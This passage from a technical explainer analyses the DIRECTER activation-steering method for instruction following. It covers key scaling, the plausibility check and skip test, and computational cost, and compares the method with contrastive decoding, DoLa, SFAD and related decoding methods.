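The softmax inside attention explains why. Take an invented attention head in which one instruction token has a score of 0.5, another has −0.5, and 98 tokens outside the instruction have 0. Multiplying the instruction's keys multiplies the first two scores by the same factor:

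| Key factor | Attention on the token scoring 0.5 | Attention on the token scoring −0.5 | Attention on the other 98 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 11.0% | under 0.1% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 60.2% | under 0.1% | 39.8% |
| 20 | 99.6% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At a factor of 20, one token already has almost all the attention, so increasing the factor further has almost no effect. If the loop started at 100 and halved the factor after each rejection, the first two reductions, to 50 and 25, would not noticeably weaken the steering in this head.

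Starting with a lower factor would not solve the problem, because heads saturate at different factors. In a head where the first token scored 2 instead of 0.5, a factor of 5 would do what 20 does here. A factor chosen to steer one head halfway would steer another fully and a third hardly at all. Removing a layer from the steered set is more predictable, because it restores ordinary attention in all of that layer's heads. Later layers still receive hidden states that steering has changed, though.

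The effect of raising the factor also levels off in the written answers. Kang and Kim found that the share of tokens that steering changed stopped rising at a factor of about 100, and accuracy on IFEval hardly moved between factors of 10 and 100,000. The accuracy runs used the plausibility check, so such large factors might still do harm without it.

They also tried multiplying the stored values instead of the keys. This needs a separate rescaling step, whereas softmax already rescales attention after a change to the keys. Scaling the values worked better than no steering, but the improvement was smaller than with scaling the keys.

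Kang and Kim's project page, *Enhancing Instruction Following via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), compares the adjustment to changing the length of a steering vector. The comparison is only an analogy, because DIRECTER does not add a vector to the hidden states.

### Weakening PASTA and SpotLight

The same loop works with any steering method whose strength can be reduced. Kang and Kim added it to PASTA and SpotLight, starting each at the setting they treated as recommended. To weaken the steering, they raised PASTA's multiplier for attention outside the instruction span from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1.0, and lowered SpotLight's target share of attention from 0.3 to 0.2, 0.1 and finally 0.

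The effect depends on how much attention the instruction already has. In a head where it starts with 10%, the two methods' formulas give these shares:

| Attempt | PASTA's factor | Instruction's share under PASTA | SpotLight's target | Instruction's share under SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 92% | 0.3 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 53% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 4 | none | none | 0 | 10% |

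The last value switches off the steering in both methods. Zhang and colleagues point out that PASTA's method is equivalent to dividing the instruction's attention by the factor before rescaling, so factors of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 multiply it by 100, 10 and 1. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's formula, SpotLight intervenes only where the instruction's share is below the target, so a target of 0 never triggers it. A target of 0.1 also does nothing in this head, but it would raise the share in a head where the instruction had only 5%.

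With steering off, the model reproduces p, whose top token always passes the check. The last attempt is therefore the fallback, and software that has stored p can reuse it. This leaves PASTA with two nonzero steering strengths and SpotLight with three, compared with six for DIRECTER in a 32-layer model. PASTA's steps are particularly coarse. In this example, the instruction's share drops straight from 53% to 10%, although a factor of 0.3 would have given 27%.

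Both schedules also include the settings that Kang and Kim found by tuning on IFEval (a factor of 0.1 for PASTA and a target of 0.1 for SpotLight). If the recommended setting fails the check at a token, the loop can still reach the tuned one.

### Immediate fallback or gradual weakening

A simpler design would use p as soon as the first steered attempt failed. It would need at most one steered run of the model per token, whereas DIRECTER can need six. In the capitals example, this design would write "The" and break the instruction, while gradual weakening produces "THE". In the JSON example, both designs write "She", but gradual weakening takes five more runs.

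Under greedy decoding, retrying at lower steering strengths affects the current token only if the top token at one of those strengths is plausible and differs from the unsteered choice. Each retry also gives a plausible but wrong token another chance to pass the check, so falling back immediately is more cautious.

Kang and Kim compared their full loop with fixed strengths that had no check, but not with immediate fallback, so it is unclear how much of DIRECTER's improvement comes from retrying with weaker steering and how much from rejecting bad tokens. Their description of the PASTA and SpotLight experiments is also slightly inconsistent. In the main text they write that the check works by "reverting to the raw prediction for implausible tokens", which sounds like immediate fallback, but in the appendix they describe the gradual schedules above. The appendix is more detailed and probably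 the better guide to what they ran.

### The next token starts at full strength

Fallback applies to one token only. At the next step, the loop starts again with all 32 layers. This suits instructions that matter only at some tokens, such as the JSON rule, but DIRECTER doesn't use earlier rejections to adjust later steps. If full strength fails at ten steps in a row, the loop still tries it first at the eleventh, unless the skip test rules out steering there.

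After a fallback, the unsteered distribution still depends on every token that earlier steering changed, so the model does not return to the answer it would have written without steering. For example, if DIRECTER accepts the single steered token "THE", capitals are likely to have a higher unsteered probability at the next step, and the model may continue in capitals even if DIRECTER rejects every later steering attempt.

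An accepted mistake can also affect later steps. If steering leads the model to write a wrong number, the unsteered distribution at later steps is conditioned on that number, and a sum based on it may become the most plausible continuation. The loop never deletes or rewrites a token, so falling back to the unsteered distribution later cannot repair the error.

### Which keys and values does a new token keep?

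Earlier steering could also affect p through the KV cache. Each new token adds a key and a value to the cache at every layer. Steering changes the output of attention in the steered layers, which changes the hidden states, and therefore the keys and values, in the layers above them. In the capitals example, the model runs once without steering and three times with it, which produces four versions of the same token's keys and values, but the cache needs only one of them.

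If the cache keeps the unsteered version, p at every later step comes from an ordinary run of the model on the text so far. If it keeps the version from the accepted steered run, part of the steering stays in the cache, and the "unsteered" distribution at later steps would be slightly steered too. The check would then compare new attempts with a reference that had already moved toward the instruction, and falling back to that reference would not remove all the steering.

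Kang and Kim do not say which version DIRECTER keeps. Their pseudocode has a single line that updates the cache with the new token. It scales a separate copy of the cache for each attempt and updates the original, which suggests that the instruction's own keys return to normal afterwards, but this does not show where the new token's keys and values come from. Their project page explains the unsteered run, the check and the removal of layers, but not what the cache stores.

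Keeping the unsteered keys and values is the safer choice for anyone implementing the method from the description, because p then remains a true unsteered distribution for the text so far. This requires no extra computation, since every step already includes an unsteered run.

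## When can steering be skipped, and what does the method cost?

DIRECTER has to compute the unsteered distribution at every step anyway, so it can use that distribution to find out in advance whether steering could make a difference. Call the most likely unsteered token u, as before, and the second most likely v. The skip test is:

If p(v) < β · p(u), use p and run no steered pass.

A pass here means one run of the model that produces one next-token distribution. The proof that skipping is safe takes two lines:

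1. Every token other than u has an unsteered probability of at most p(v), which is below β · p(u), so none of them can pass the plausibility check.
2. A steered distribution can therefore pass only if its top token is u, which greedy decoding would write without steering.

The proof uses only p, so it holds for any steering method at any strength. DIRECTER skips steering at a step when the top two logits differ by more than ln(1/β), which is 0.69 at β = 0.5.

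In the capitals example, "THE" has 62.5% of the probability of "The", so DIRECTER tries steering at β = 0.5. At β = 0.7, it would skip steering and write "The". On their project page, Kang and Kim illustrate the test with a top token at 90% and a second token at 5%, far below the cut-off of 45%. The test depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, although they describe the condition as a large gap. At β = 0.5, DIRECTER tries steering when the probabilities are 50% and 26%, a gap of 24 points, but skips it when they are 10% and 4%, a gap of 6 points.

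A check that compared the full distributions p̃ and p could not use this shortcut, because it would need p̃ first. Kang and Kim give this as one reason for testing only the top token.

### How often does DIRECTER try to steer?

DIRECTER always skips steering when the top token u has a probability above 1/(1 + β), because no other token can then pass the plausibility check. This threshold is about 0.67 at β = 0.5 and 0.77 at β = 0.3. DIRECTER can also skip steering below the threshold. At β = 0.5, for example, it skips when the top token has probability 0.40 and the next has 0.15.

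Language models are above this level most of the time. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, recorded the top token's probability while two small models answered 500 chat prompts, for 128 tokens each:

| Top token's probability | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.343 | 0.391 |
| 25th percentile | 0.846 | 0.886 |
| Median | 0.969 | 0.988 |
| Mean | 0.845 | 0.871 |

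Sharma studies speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. One acceptance rule in the study has the same form as the plausibility check. It accepts a drafted token if the token's probability under the larger model exceeds a set fraction of that model's highest token probability.

At least three quarters of the steps in the table lie above both 0.67 and 0.77, so with these models and prompts DIRECTER would try steering at no more than a quarter of steps, whether β was 0.5 or 0.3. This is an inference, since Sharma did no steering and Kang and Kim used other models. Prompts full of formatting rules may also make a model's predictions less certain than ordinary chat does.

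Entropy figures also suggest that steering can often be skipped. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and is zero when one token has all of it. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that when models reason step by step, about half of the tokens they write have an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% have an entropy above 0.672. At β = 0.5, the skip test lets DIRECTER try steering only if the second most likely token has at least half the probability of the most likely one. The lowest entropy that meets this condition is 0.637 (using natural logarithms), when the two tokens have probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. So on that text, DIRECTER would try steering at little more than 20% of tokens, and possibly fewer.

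The uncertainty also seems to be brief. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) describes HEST, a method that steers only where entropy exceeds a threshold. On grade-school maths problems, a small Qwen model had a median entropy of 1.44 at these points and 0.048 one token later. Once the model has generated the start of a phrase, the continuation is mostly predictable, and DIRECTER would leave it unsteered.

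This means DIRECTER intervenes much less often than "steering at every step" suggests. It also means that DIRECTER does not try to steer the model when it is confidently about to break an instruction.

### Skipping can change the text under sampling

The proof above relies on greedy decoding, where only the top token matters. With sampling, skipping steering can change the output. Suppose "The" has an unsteered probability of 0.70 and "THE" has 0.20. At β = 0.5 the cut-off is 0.35, which only "The" passes, so DIRECTER skips steering and sampling produces "THE" 20% of the time. Without the skip test, steering might have moved the two probabilities to 0.50 and 0.45. "The" would still be the top token, so the check would accept the steered distribution, and sampling would produce "THE" 45% of the time.

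Kang and Kim write that skipping saves computation "without performance degradation", which is right for their experiments because all of them use greedy decoding. However, their overview pseudocode includes the skip test, while the detailed version omits it and ends each step by sampling a token. Someone who samples could therefore get different text depending on which version they follow. The difference is greatest at β = 1, where DIRECTER with the skip test never steers, apart from ties, so sampling draws from the unsteered distribution.

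Even under greedy decoding, skipping steering is guaranteed to leave the output unchanged only if the KV cache keeps the unsteered keys and values. Otherwise, steering a step and skipping it leave different cache entries even when both produce the same token, so later predictions could differ. HEST relies on this kind of lasting effect. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* explains that HEST's edit changes the keys and values cached for the edited token in the layers above, and so influences everything the model writes afterwards.

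Other methods skip passes at confident steps without such a guarantee. When the model's confidence is below a threshold, *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) makes a second prediction from a context in which placeholders replace some of the recent tokens, and uses it to adjust the logits of the first. The threshold is a judgement about where the adjustment is likely to help, and a skipped adjustment might have changed the token. DIRECTER's test follows from β, so it has no separate threshold to tune.

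### Passes per token

In a 32-layer model, a step where steering is skipped takes one pass. A step where the check accepts the first attempt takes two, one without steering and one with all 32 layers steered. Each halving of the number of steered layers adds another pass, so a step that gets down to a single layer takes seven, whether or not that last attempt succeeds. The capitals example took four passes, and the JSON example, which ended in fallback, took seven. A model with L layers needs at most ⌊log₂ L⌋ + 2 passes per step.

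Without the skip test, every token would need at least two passes, so the model would run at roughly half its normal speed or less.

The saving is harder to keep when a server generates several answers as a batch. In HEST, one uncertain answer makes the whole batch run an extra pass, and a simple implementation of DIRECTER would have the same problem. If each of eight answers independently skipped steering at 80% of its steps, the batch would still need a steered pass at 83% of steps. Software that could run the extra pass for only the uncertain answers would avoid most of this computation.

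### Measured speed and memory

Kang and Kim measured how much the method slows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, was about 16% lower than without steering, and the time per token was about 20% higher. These figures describe nearly the same slowdown, since taking 20% longer per token means producing 17% fewer tokens per second. Their project page gives throughput as 90% of normal, higher than the paper's figure of about 84%.

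| | No steering | Worked examples in the prompt | SpotLight | DIRECTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 0.028 s | 0.031 s | 0.038 s | 1.160 s |
| Memory growth during generation | 94 MB | 100 MB | 141 MB | 185 MB |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 387 | 329 | 407 | 388 |

Answers were almost exactly as long with DIRECTER as without steering, so a difference in length doesn't distort that comparison.

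The time per token gives another rough estimate of how often DIRECTER steers. If a steered pass takes as long as an unsteered one, 20% more time means about 0.2 extra passes per token. DIRECTER could be steering at 20% of steps and accepting every first attempt, or steering at about 3% of steps and using all six attempts each time. The true share is probably in between, or lower if the 20% also includes other work such as scaling the keys. This agrees with the estimates from top probabilities and entropy, although the estimates come from different models.

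DIRECTER's throughput was more than twice SpotLight's. SpotLight adjusts the attention scores at every step, which requires a second softmax. DIRECTER changes the stored keys and then runs attention as usual, so it also works with FlashAttention, a widely used program that speeds up attention by never storing the full table of scores. Methods that edit those scores cannot use standard FlashAttention.

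DIRECTER needs little extra memory. Its memory use grows by 91 MB more than in ordinary generation, about 0.6% of the roughly 15.5 GB in use. Kang and Kim attribute the difference to the attention outputs they collect to rank the layers. Their code keeps requesting these outputs throughout the answer, and they expect that turning this off after the ranking would remove most of the difference.

### Why short answers suffer most

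Nearly all of the delay before the first token comes from the layer ranking, which steers each of the 32 layers in turn. The extra 1.13 seconds is about 35 milliseconds per layer, close to the 28 milliseconds the model takes to produce an ordinary first token.

The ranking takes the same time regardless of the answer's length. If ordinary generation took 25 milliseconds per token, an invented but plausible speed, the ranking alone would make a 10-token answer take about five and a half times as long and a 50-token answer almost twice as long. It would add only 12% to the time for an answer of average length, 387 tokens.

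Going by the first-token times Kang and Kim report, SpotLight would finish a one-token answer, such as "yes" or the letter of a multiple-choice option, about 30 times faster than DIRECTER. DIRECTER generates later tokens faster, but it first has to make up a delay of more than a second. Their claim that DIRECTER remains faster even when the model generates very few tokens therefore can't hold for the shortest answers.

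The delay could grow with prompt length if each ranking run processes the whole prompt again. The list tasks in LIFBench would then be an especially bad case, because they ask for a single item from a very long list. Kang and Kim don't report a separate first-token time for these tasks.

Kang and Kim left PASTA out of the timings because most of its computation happens before use, when it searches for the heads to steer. With 1,000 examples, 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, that search takes 1,024,000 passes. DIRECTER needs no examples, but it repeats its ranking for every prompt. At 32 steered passes per prompt, it reaches the same total after 32,000 prompts. Kang and Kim ran PASTA with only 10 examples, and DIRECTER matches that search's total after 320 prompts, fewer than the 541 in IFEval. PASTA can therefore require less computation for one fixed task with heavy use, while DIRECTER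 suits instructions that change from prompt to prompt.

### Repeated attempts rarely help when the model is confident

Kang and Kim also examined how often steering changed the token for different numbers of attempts and different probabilities of the unsteered top token. When that probability was high, even several attempts seldom changed the token, though the extra passes took time.

The size of the plausible set helps explain this. At β = 0.5, the skip test already skips every step with a top probability above 0.67. At a top probability of 0.60, the cut-off is 0.30, so at most one other token can qualify. Steering can then change the text only by bringing that token to the top. If strong steering favours some other token, each attempt fails until the steering is weak enough for the original token to return. At a top probability of 0.40, up to three other tokens can qualify, so a retry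 has more chances of bringing one to the top.

Kang and Kim think the method could be made faster here, but they did not test how. One option would be a stricter skip test that allows steering only when the second token has at least, say, 70% of the top probability, while the check still accepts tokens at 50%. Another would be to stop after two attempts. Either change would lose some useful corrections, including "THE" in the capitals example, which has 62.5% of the top probability and passed only on the third attempt.

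For short answers, the layer ranking is the better place to save time. DIRECTER could delay the ranking until an attempt fails, and would never need it if every first attempt in an answer passed. Steering layers in random order would avoid the ranking, but Kang and Kim found that this lowered accuracy.

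## How does the check differ from the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding?

DIRECTER and contrastive decoding use the same kind of threshold, but contrastive decoding tests every token, bans the ones that fail and picks the best of the rest. DIRECTER tests only the top token of the steered distribution. If that token fails, DIRECTER discards the whole distribution and steers more weakly. The two rules often lead to the same token under greedy decoding, but under sampling DIRECTER can choose tokens that contrastive decoding would ban, because it checks only the top token.

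### Subtracting a weaker model's prediction

Contrastive decoding runs two language models on the same text, a large "expert" and a small "amateur". Li and colleagues used OPT-13B as the expert and OPT-125M, which has about a hundredth as many parameters, as the amateur. Large models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off topic, and small models do so more often. If both models give a token high probability, it may be one of these bad habits. If only the expert does, the token probably reflects something the larger model has learned. The method therefore scores each token z by the difference between the two:

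score(z) = log p_expert(z) − log p_amateur(z), if p_expert(z) ≥ β · (highest expert probability)

score(z) = −∞, otherwise

The condition on the first line is the adaptive plausibility constraint, and the tokens that meet it form the plausible set. Li and colleagues set β to 0.1 throughout.

In one example from the contrastive decoding paper, the text has already named Honolulu, Hawaii as a person's birthplace. The expert gives "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" high probability again, so greedy decoding repeats them. The expert gives the birth year, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the amateur gives it far less, so contrastive decoding selects the year.

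Within the plausible set, a token's score depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. A token with probability 0.80 under both models scores 0, while one with 0.12 under the expert and 0.03 under the amateur scores higher, at 1.39. The constraint is the only part of the method that depends on a token's absolute probability.

### Two errors that the constraint corrects

Without the constraint, some absurd tokens get high scores. In the birthplace example, the expert gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the amateur gives it 8 in a hundred trillion. The expert's probability is almost 40,000 times the amateur's, so the token scores 10.6, the highest of any token. For "1961" to score as much, the amateur would have to give it a probability of about one in 400,000.

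The constraint rules out "NetMessage" at every step, however flat the expert's distribution is. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the top token always has a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is therefore at least 2 in a million, which is hundreds of times the probability of "NetMessage".

The score also penalises tokens that are obviously right. In the earlier "unicorn" example, the expert and the amateur both give "orn" a probability close to 1 after "unic", so its score is only 0.0006. A token with one chance in a million under the expert and one in two million under the amateur would score 0.69. Here the constraint leaves "orn" as the only candidate, so it is chosen whatever its score.

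Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the constraint, with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) as the expert:

| Measure | With the constraint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (similarity to human text, higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity (how unexpected the text is to a language model) | 17.77 | about 200,000 |
| Coherence with the prompt | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Diversity (lack of repeated phrases) | 0.89 | 1.00 |

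The perfect diversity score comes from the same failure, because a string of near-random tokens rarely repeats a phrase. The ablation shows that subtraction is useless without the constraint, but not how much the subtraction contributes to the final quality.

Activation steering doesn't have quite the same problem, because a steered distribution comes from a full run of the model. A token does not rise to the top just because one tiny probability is much larger than another. In the capitals example, "ALL" rises because steering has changed what the model computes. The "unicorn" problem also mostly disappears, since a token that is near-certain with and without steering stays on top. Removing DIRECTER's check should therefore do less damage than removing the constraint from contrastive decoding, so the collapse to 0.01 is only weak evidence that the check helps.

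### Later versions of the constraint

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) replaces the amateur with an earlier layer of the same model. It applies the model's output step to that layer's hidden state to get a rough early prediction, then subtracts the early log-probabilities from the final layer's. At each step, it uses the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. The reasoning is that factual knowledge tends to enter in later layers. In the paper's example, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the later layers. DoLa keeps contrastive decoding's plausibility constraint, with β = 0.1 and the final layer as the reference.

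DoLa shows two limits of the constraint. When Chuang and colleagues scored ready-made answers to multiple-choice questions, they replaced −∞ with −1,000, because a single banned token would otherwise give the whole answer a score of −∞. They also added a repetition penalty, because the method tended to repeat earlier sentences in long chains of reasoning. The constraint doesn't prevent this, since a token that repeats earlier text can be highly probable.

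The constraint also doesn't prevent a loss of accuracy. Chuang and colleagues ran contrastive decoding with LLaMA-7B as the amateur, and the share of grade-school maths problems that LLaMA-13B solved fell from 16.7% to 9.1%, while DoLa raised it from 16.7% to 18.0%. Both methods used the same threshold, so every token in the wrong solutions had passed it. O'Brien and Lewis found that contrastive decoding can improve reasoning, so the loss depends on the set-up.

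*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies a related method to models that describe images. It runs the model once on the original image and once on a copy blurred with random noise. When the noise hides a black banana, for example, the model relies on what it learned from text and favours "yellow" or "green". The main setting doubles the logits from the original image and subtracts those from the noisy copy. The constraint again uses β = 0.1, with the original image as the reference. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding fails to reduce object hallucinations, which leaves open whether the threshold accounts for some of the reported gains.

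In contrastive decoding, DoLa and the image method, the plausible set comes from the main model's ordinary prediction. DIRECTER does the same when it takes the cut-off from p.

As precedents for their check, Kang and Kim cite contrastive decoding, DoLa and a defence against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. They say all three "compare top-token preferences across distributions", but the defence selects tokens quite differently. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) train a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each of the first few steps, they list the most likely tokens under the original model and under the copy, extend both lists until they share a set number of tokens, and keep only the shared tokens as candidates. They then move the candidates' probabilities from the original model's values toward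 the copy's, and often beyond them.

Xu and colleagues' defence does not require a token to reach a set share of the top token's probability. It could hardly work if it did, because it is meant to let an unlikely token win. Suppose a jailbreak gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.01. Even at β = 0.1, the plausibility check has a cut-off of 0.09 and rejects "Sorry". A rule based on rank can keep "Sorry" because it is still near the top of both lists.

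### When the reference already contains the instruction

*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two prompts given to one model. The positive prompt asks for the wanted behaviour, such as answering from a supplied document, and the negative prompt asks for the opposite. The method subtracts a multiple of the log-probabilities under the negative prompt from those under the positive prompt. It then adds the chosen token to both texts, so that both contain the same output so far.

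The plausible set comes from the positive prompt, which already includes the added instruction, so the constraint does not exclude a bad token that the instruction itself makes likely. DIRECTER has a similar limitation. In Kang and Kim's refusal test, the prompt for the unsteered run also included the added instruction, so the check could detect only harm from the extra emphasis, not harm from the instruction.

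Some logits from this work show what the choice of β means in practice. Bi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat false statements, such as "The official language of France is English", and wanted the answer to follow them. In three of their cases, the positive prompt was not enough, and the model still preferred the answer it had learned in training:

| Wanted token | Top token | Logit gap | Wanted token's share of the top probability | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
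|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "English" | "French" | 0.52 | 60% | passes | passes |
| "Arabic" | "Spanish" | 1.29 | 27% | passes | fails |
| "Australia" | "Europe" | 4.64 | 1% | fails | fails |

At DIRECTER's threshold, only "English" could replace the learned answer, while the looser threshold would also allow "Arabic". Neither threshold would allow "Australia", however strong the contrast or steering.

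The text can get worse even when every token passes the plausibility constraint. On Llama-3-8B, PromptCD raised the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely from 12% to 95%, but an automatic fluency score fell from 7.46 to 5.95. On Llama-2-7B, fluency rose slightly.

### Three ways to handle an implausible token

Suppose full steering in the capitals example gives these probabilities. The steered values are invented:

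| Token | Unsteered | Steered at all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| "THE" | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| "Here" | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| "ALL" | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| All others together | 0.18 | 0.02 |

As before, only "The" and "THE" are plausible at β = 0.5.

A ban like the one in contrastive decoding removes every token except "The" and "THE". Decoding then picks "THE", which has the higher steered probability (0.06 against 0.01).

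A milder rule leaves implausible tokens at their unsteered logits and lets steering raise the others but not lower them. *SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses this rule to combine two models. Applied here at full strength, with log-probabilities as the logits, it gives each plausible token the higher of its steered and unsteered values. Steering lowered both "The" and "THE" because "ALL" took nearly all the probability, so both keep their unsteered values and the model writes "The". If plausible tokens always took their steered values, "The" would drop to 0.01 and "THE" to 0.06, and the model would write "Here", which stays at 0.15.

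DIRECTER weakens the steering until "THE" passes at 8 layers, as in the earlier trace.

| Rule | Token written | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | "THE" | 2 |
| Raise only | "The" | 2 |
| DIRECTER | "THE" | 4 |

### When the three rules agree

Under greedy decoding, the outcome depends on the top token at full steering strength:

- If steering leaves "The" on top, all three rules write "The".
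- If "The" is the only plausible token, all three write it whatever steering does.
- If steering brings another plausible token to the top, the ban and DIRECTER both write that token. The raise-only rule writes it only if its steered probability is higher than the unsteered probability of "The". With "THE" at 0.35 and "The" at 0.30 after steering, it would still write "The", which had 0.40 before.
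- If steering brings an implausible token to the top, the rules can disagree.

A ban and DIRECTER can therefore differ only at steps where DIRECTER's first attempt fails. This happens in the earlier JSON example, where DIRECTER fell back to "She" although "First" was also plausible. If full steering gave "step" a probability of 0.97, "First" 0.002 and "She" 0.001, a ban would select "First".

Whether that is an improvement depends on how reliable the remaining distribution is. The case for DIRECTER is that a top token like "step" or "ALL" is a sign of excessive steering, so the order of the tokens below it may be wrong too. A difference between 0.002 and 0.001 in such a distribution could easily be noise. Weaker steering gives the model another chance to make a sensible prediction.

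Contrastive decoding provides some contrary evidence. Without the plausibility constraint, its top-ranked tokens are mostly junk, as the MAUVE score of 0.01 shows, but once the constraint removes them, the ranking of the remaining tokens is good enough to produce fluent text. This may not carry over to steering, because the junk in contrastive decoding comes from dividing one tiny probability by another, which doesn't disturb the scores of common tokens. When steering puts too much of a head's attention on the instruction, it can disturb the scores of all tokens at once.

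Kang and Kim report no comparison with a simple ban. The other tests they tried also accept or reject the whole distribution, so readers can't tell from their results whether the repeated attempts are worth the extra computation. In a 32-layer model, a ban needs at most two runs per token, against seven for DIRECTER, and it can use the same skip test. The ban would therefore be the better choice if the two were equally accurate.

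### What SFAD's rule guarantees

SFAD uses a small model to correct a larger one. The small model, Qwen3-1.7B, has extra training to follow supplied documents, and the large one is Qwen3-14B. When their predictions conflict strongly and the small model is confident, SFAD changes the large model's logits:

new logit of z = large(z) + λ · max(0, small(z) − large(z)), if z is plausible

new logit of z = large(z), otherwise

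Here large(z) and small(z) are the two models' logits for z, and λ is a strength between 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues write that their mask limits corrections to tokens that are plausible under the large model. But their formula computes the plausible set from the small model, which does the steering. If the steered run takes the small model's place, their threshold of 0.1 gives a cut-off of 0.09, and "ALL" is the only plausible token. The rule then raises "ALL" from a relative weight of 0.02 to 0.90, while the other tokens keep their combined weight of 0.98, so "ALL" becomes the top token with 48% of the probability. The version in the comparison above avoids this because it takes the plausible set from p.

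Their first theorem is meant to limit how far the rule can move the distribution. It uses total variation distance, half the sum of the changes in every token's probability, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Write p for the large model's distribution, S for the plausible set, Δ(z) for max(0, small(z) − large(z)), and Z for the sum of p(z) · exp(λΔ(z)) over all tokens, with Δ set to zero outside S. The theorem states that

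distance ≤ ½ Σ p(z) · |exp(λΔ(z))/Z − 1| + ½ · |1 − 1/Z| · (1 − p(S)), summed over z in S

The proof derives an equality, so the right-hand side is the distance written in another form and doesn't limit it to any fixed value below 1. In the example with "ALL", Z is 1.88 and both sides equal 0.46. If every logit from the steering side were 5 higher, "ALL" would have more than 99% of the probability and both sides would equal 0.97.

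Adding 5 to every logit leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so it should not matter, but it can change SFAD's result because SFAD subtracts the raw logits of two separate models. The version that takes its plausible set from p has the same problem. Adding 3 to all the steered logits would change its answer from "The" to "THE", which would get 62% of the probability. Using log-probabilities removes this effect.

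When the plausible set is taken from p, the rule guarantees that steering never makes an implausible token more likely than it was before. Each token outside the set keeps its original weight, which is then divided by Z, and Z is never less than 1.

That is weaker than a ban. Chen and colleagues remark that the mask ensures the model "never samples tokens that are linguistically nonsensical", but they prove in their second theorem that any token with a nonzero probability still has a nonzero probability after masking. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so sampling can still produce a nonsensical token.

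In practice, the mask made a modest difference. On XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, Chen and colleagues measured overlap with the reference summary and agreement with the article:

| Setting | Overlap (ROUGE-L) | Agreement (AlignScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 13.67 | 72.86 |
| SFAD without the mask | 14.78 | 87.49 |
| SFAD, threshold 0.1 | 16.32 | 87.37 |
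| SFAD, threshold 0.5 | 15.42 | 81.12 |

Removing the mask lowered overlap by 1.5 points and barely changed agreement, a much smaller effect than the collapse in contrastive decoding. This is probably because SFAD never raises a token's logit above the one the small model gave it, so a token like "NetMessage", which is very unlikely under both models, stays unlikely. The stricter threshold lowered agreement by 6 points, presumably because it blocked useful corrections.

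### The gap under sampling

Because DIRECTER checks only the top token, sampling can still pick one that would have failed. Suppose steering gives "THE" 0.50, "ALL" 0.30, "The" 0.15 and everything else 0.05. These are the chances of each token under the three rules at β = 0.5:

| Token | DIRECTER | Ban | Raise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "THE" | 50% | 77% | 40% |
| "The" | 15% | 23% | 32% |
| "ALL" | 30% | 0% | 1.6% |
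| All others | 5% | 0% | 26% |

Only the ban rules out "ALL" completely. The raise-only rule brings it slightly below its unsteered 2%.

The gap can be wider than this, because a plausible token only needs a higher probability than each other token individually. It could have a probability of 0.10 while eleven implausible tokens have 0.08 each. The check would accept that distribution, and sampling would produce one of the eleven implausible tokens 88% of the time.

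Min-p, the sampling filter with the same form of threshold, would not remove "ALL" if it ran on the steered distribution, even at a threshold of 0.5, because "ALL" has 60% of the steered probability of "THE". The filter has to use the unsteered probabilities, where "ALL" has 5% of the top token's probability.

But a ban at β = 0.5 is strict for sampling. It also removes "Here", which is a good first word if one ignores the instruction, and at many steps it would leave only one token, which defeats the purpose of sampling. At β = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.04, which keeps "Here" and still removes "ALL". Li and colleagues tried sampling within the plausible set at that setting, and the text remained reasonable, with a MAUVE score of 0.85 against 0.92 for their usual search.

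The two rules are also easy to combine. DIRECTER could accept or reject a steered distribution at β = 0.5 as it does now, then ban every token whose unsteered probability is below a looser cut-off before sampling. It already has these probabilities, so the ban would need no extra run of the model, and it would change nothing under greedy decoding. Kang and Kim's experiments use greedy decoding, so they don't measure the size of the problem or the value of this remedy.

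## Does the check improve instruction following without harming the output?

In Kang and Kim's tests, DIRECTER made models follow instructions more often without measurable loss of text quality. On their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average of seven scores rose from 70.0 to 76.5, compared with 72.1 for the best of the tuned alternatives. Gains on other models were smaller, and it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from emphasising the instruction.

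### Seven scores on one model

The main comparison uses greedy decoding with β at 0.5 and covers three benchmarks. The first, IFEval, has 541 prompts with 834 checkable instructions, according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). One accuracy figure is the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction, and another is the share of individual instructions it followed. Each is the average of a strict score and a looser one that allows small variations such as extra whitespace.

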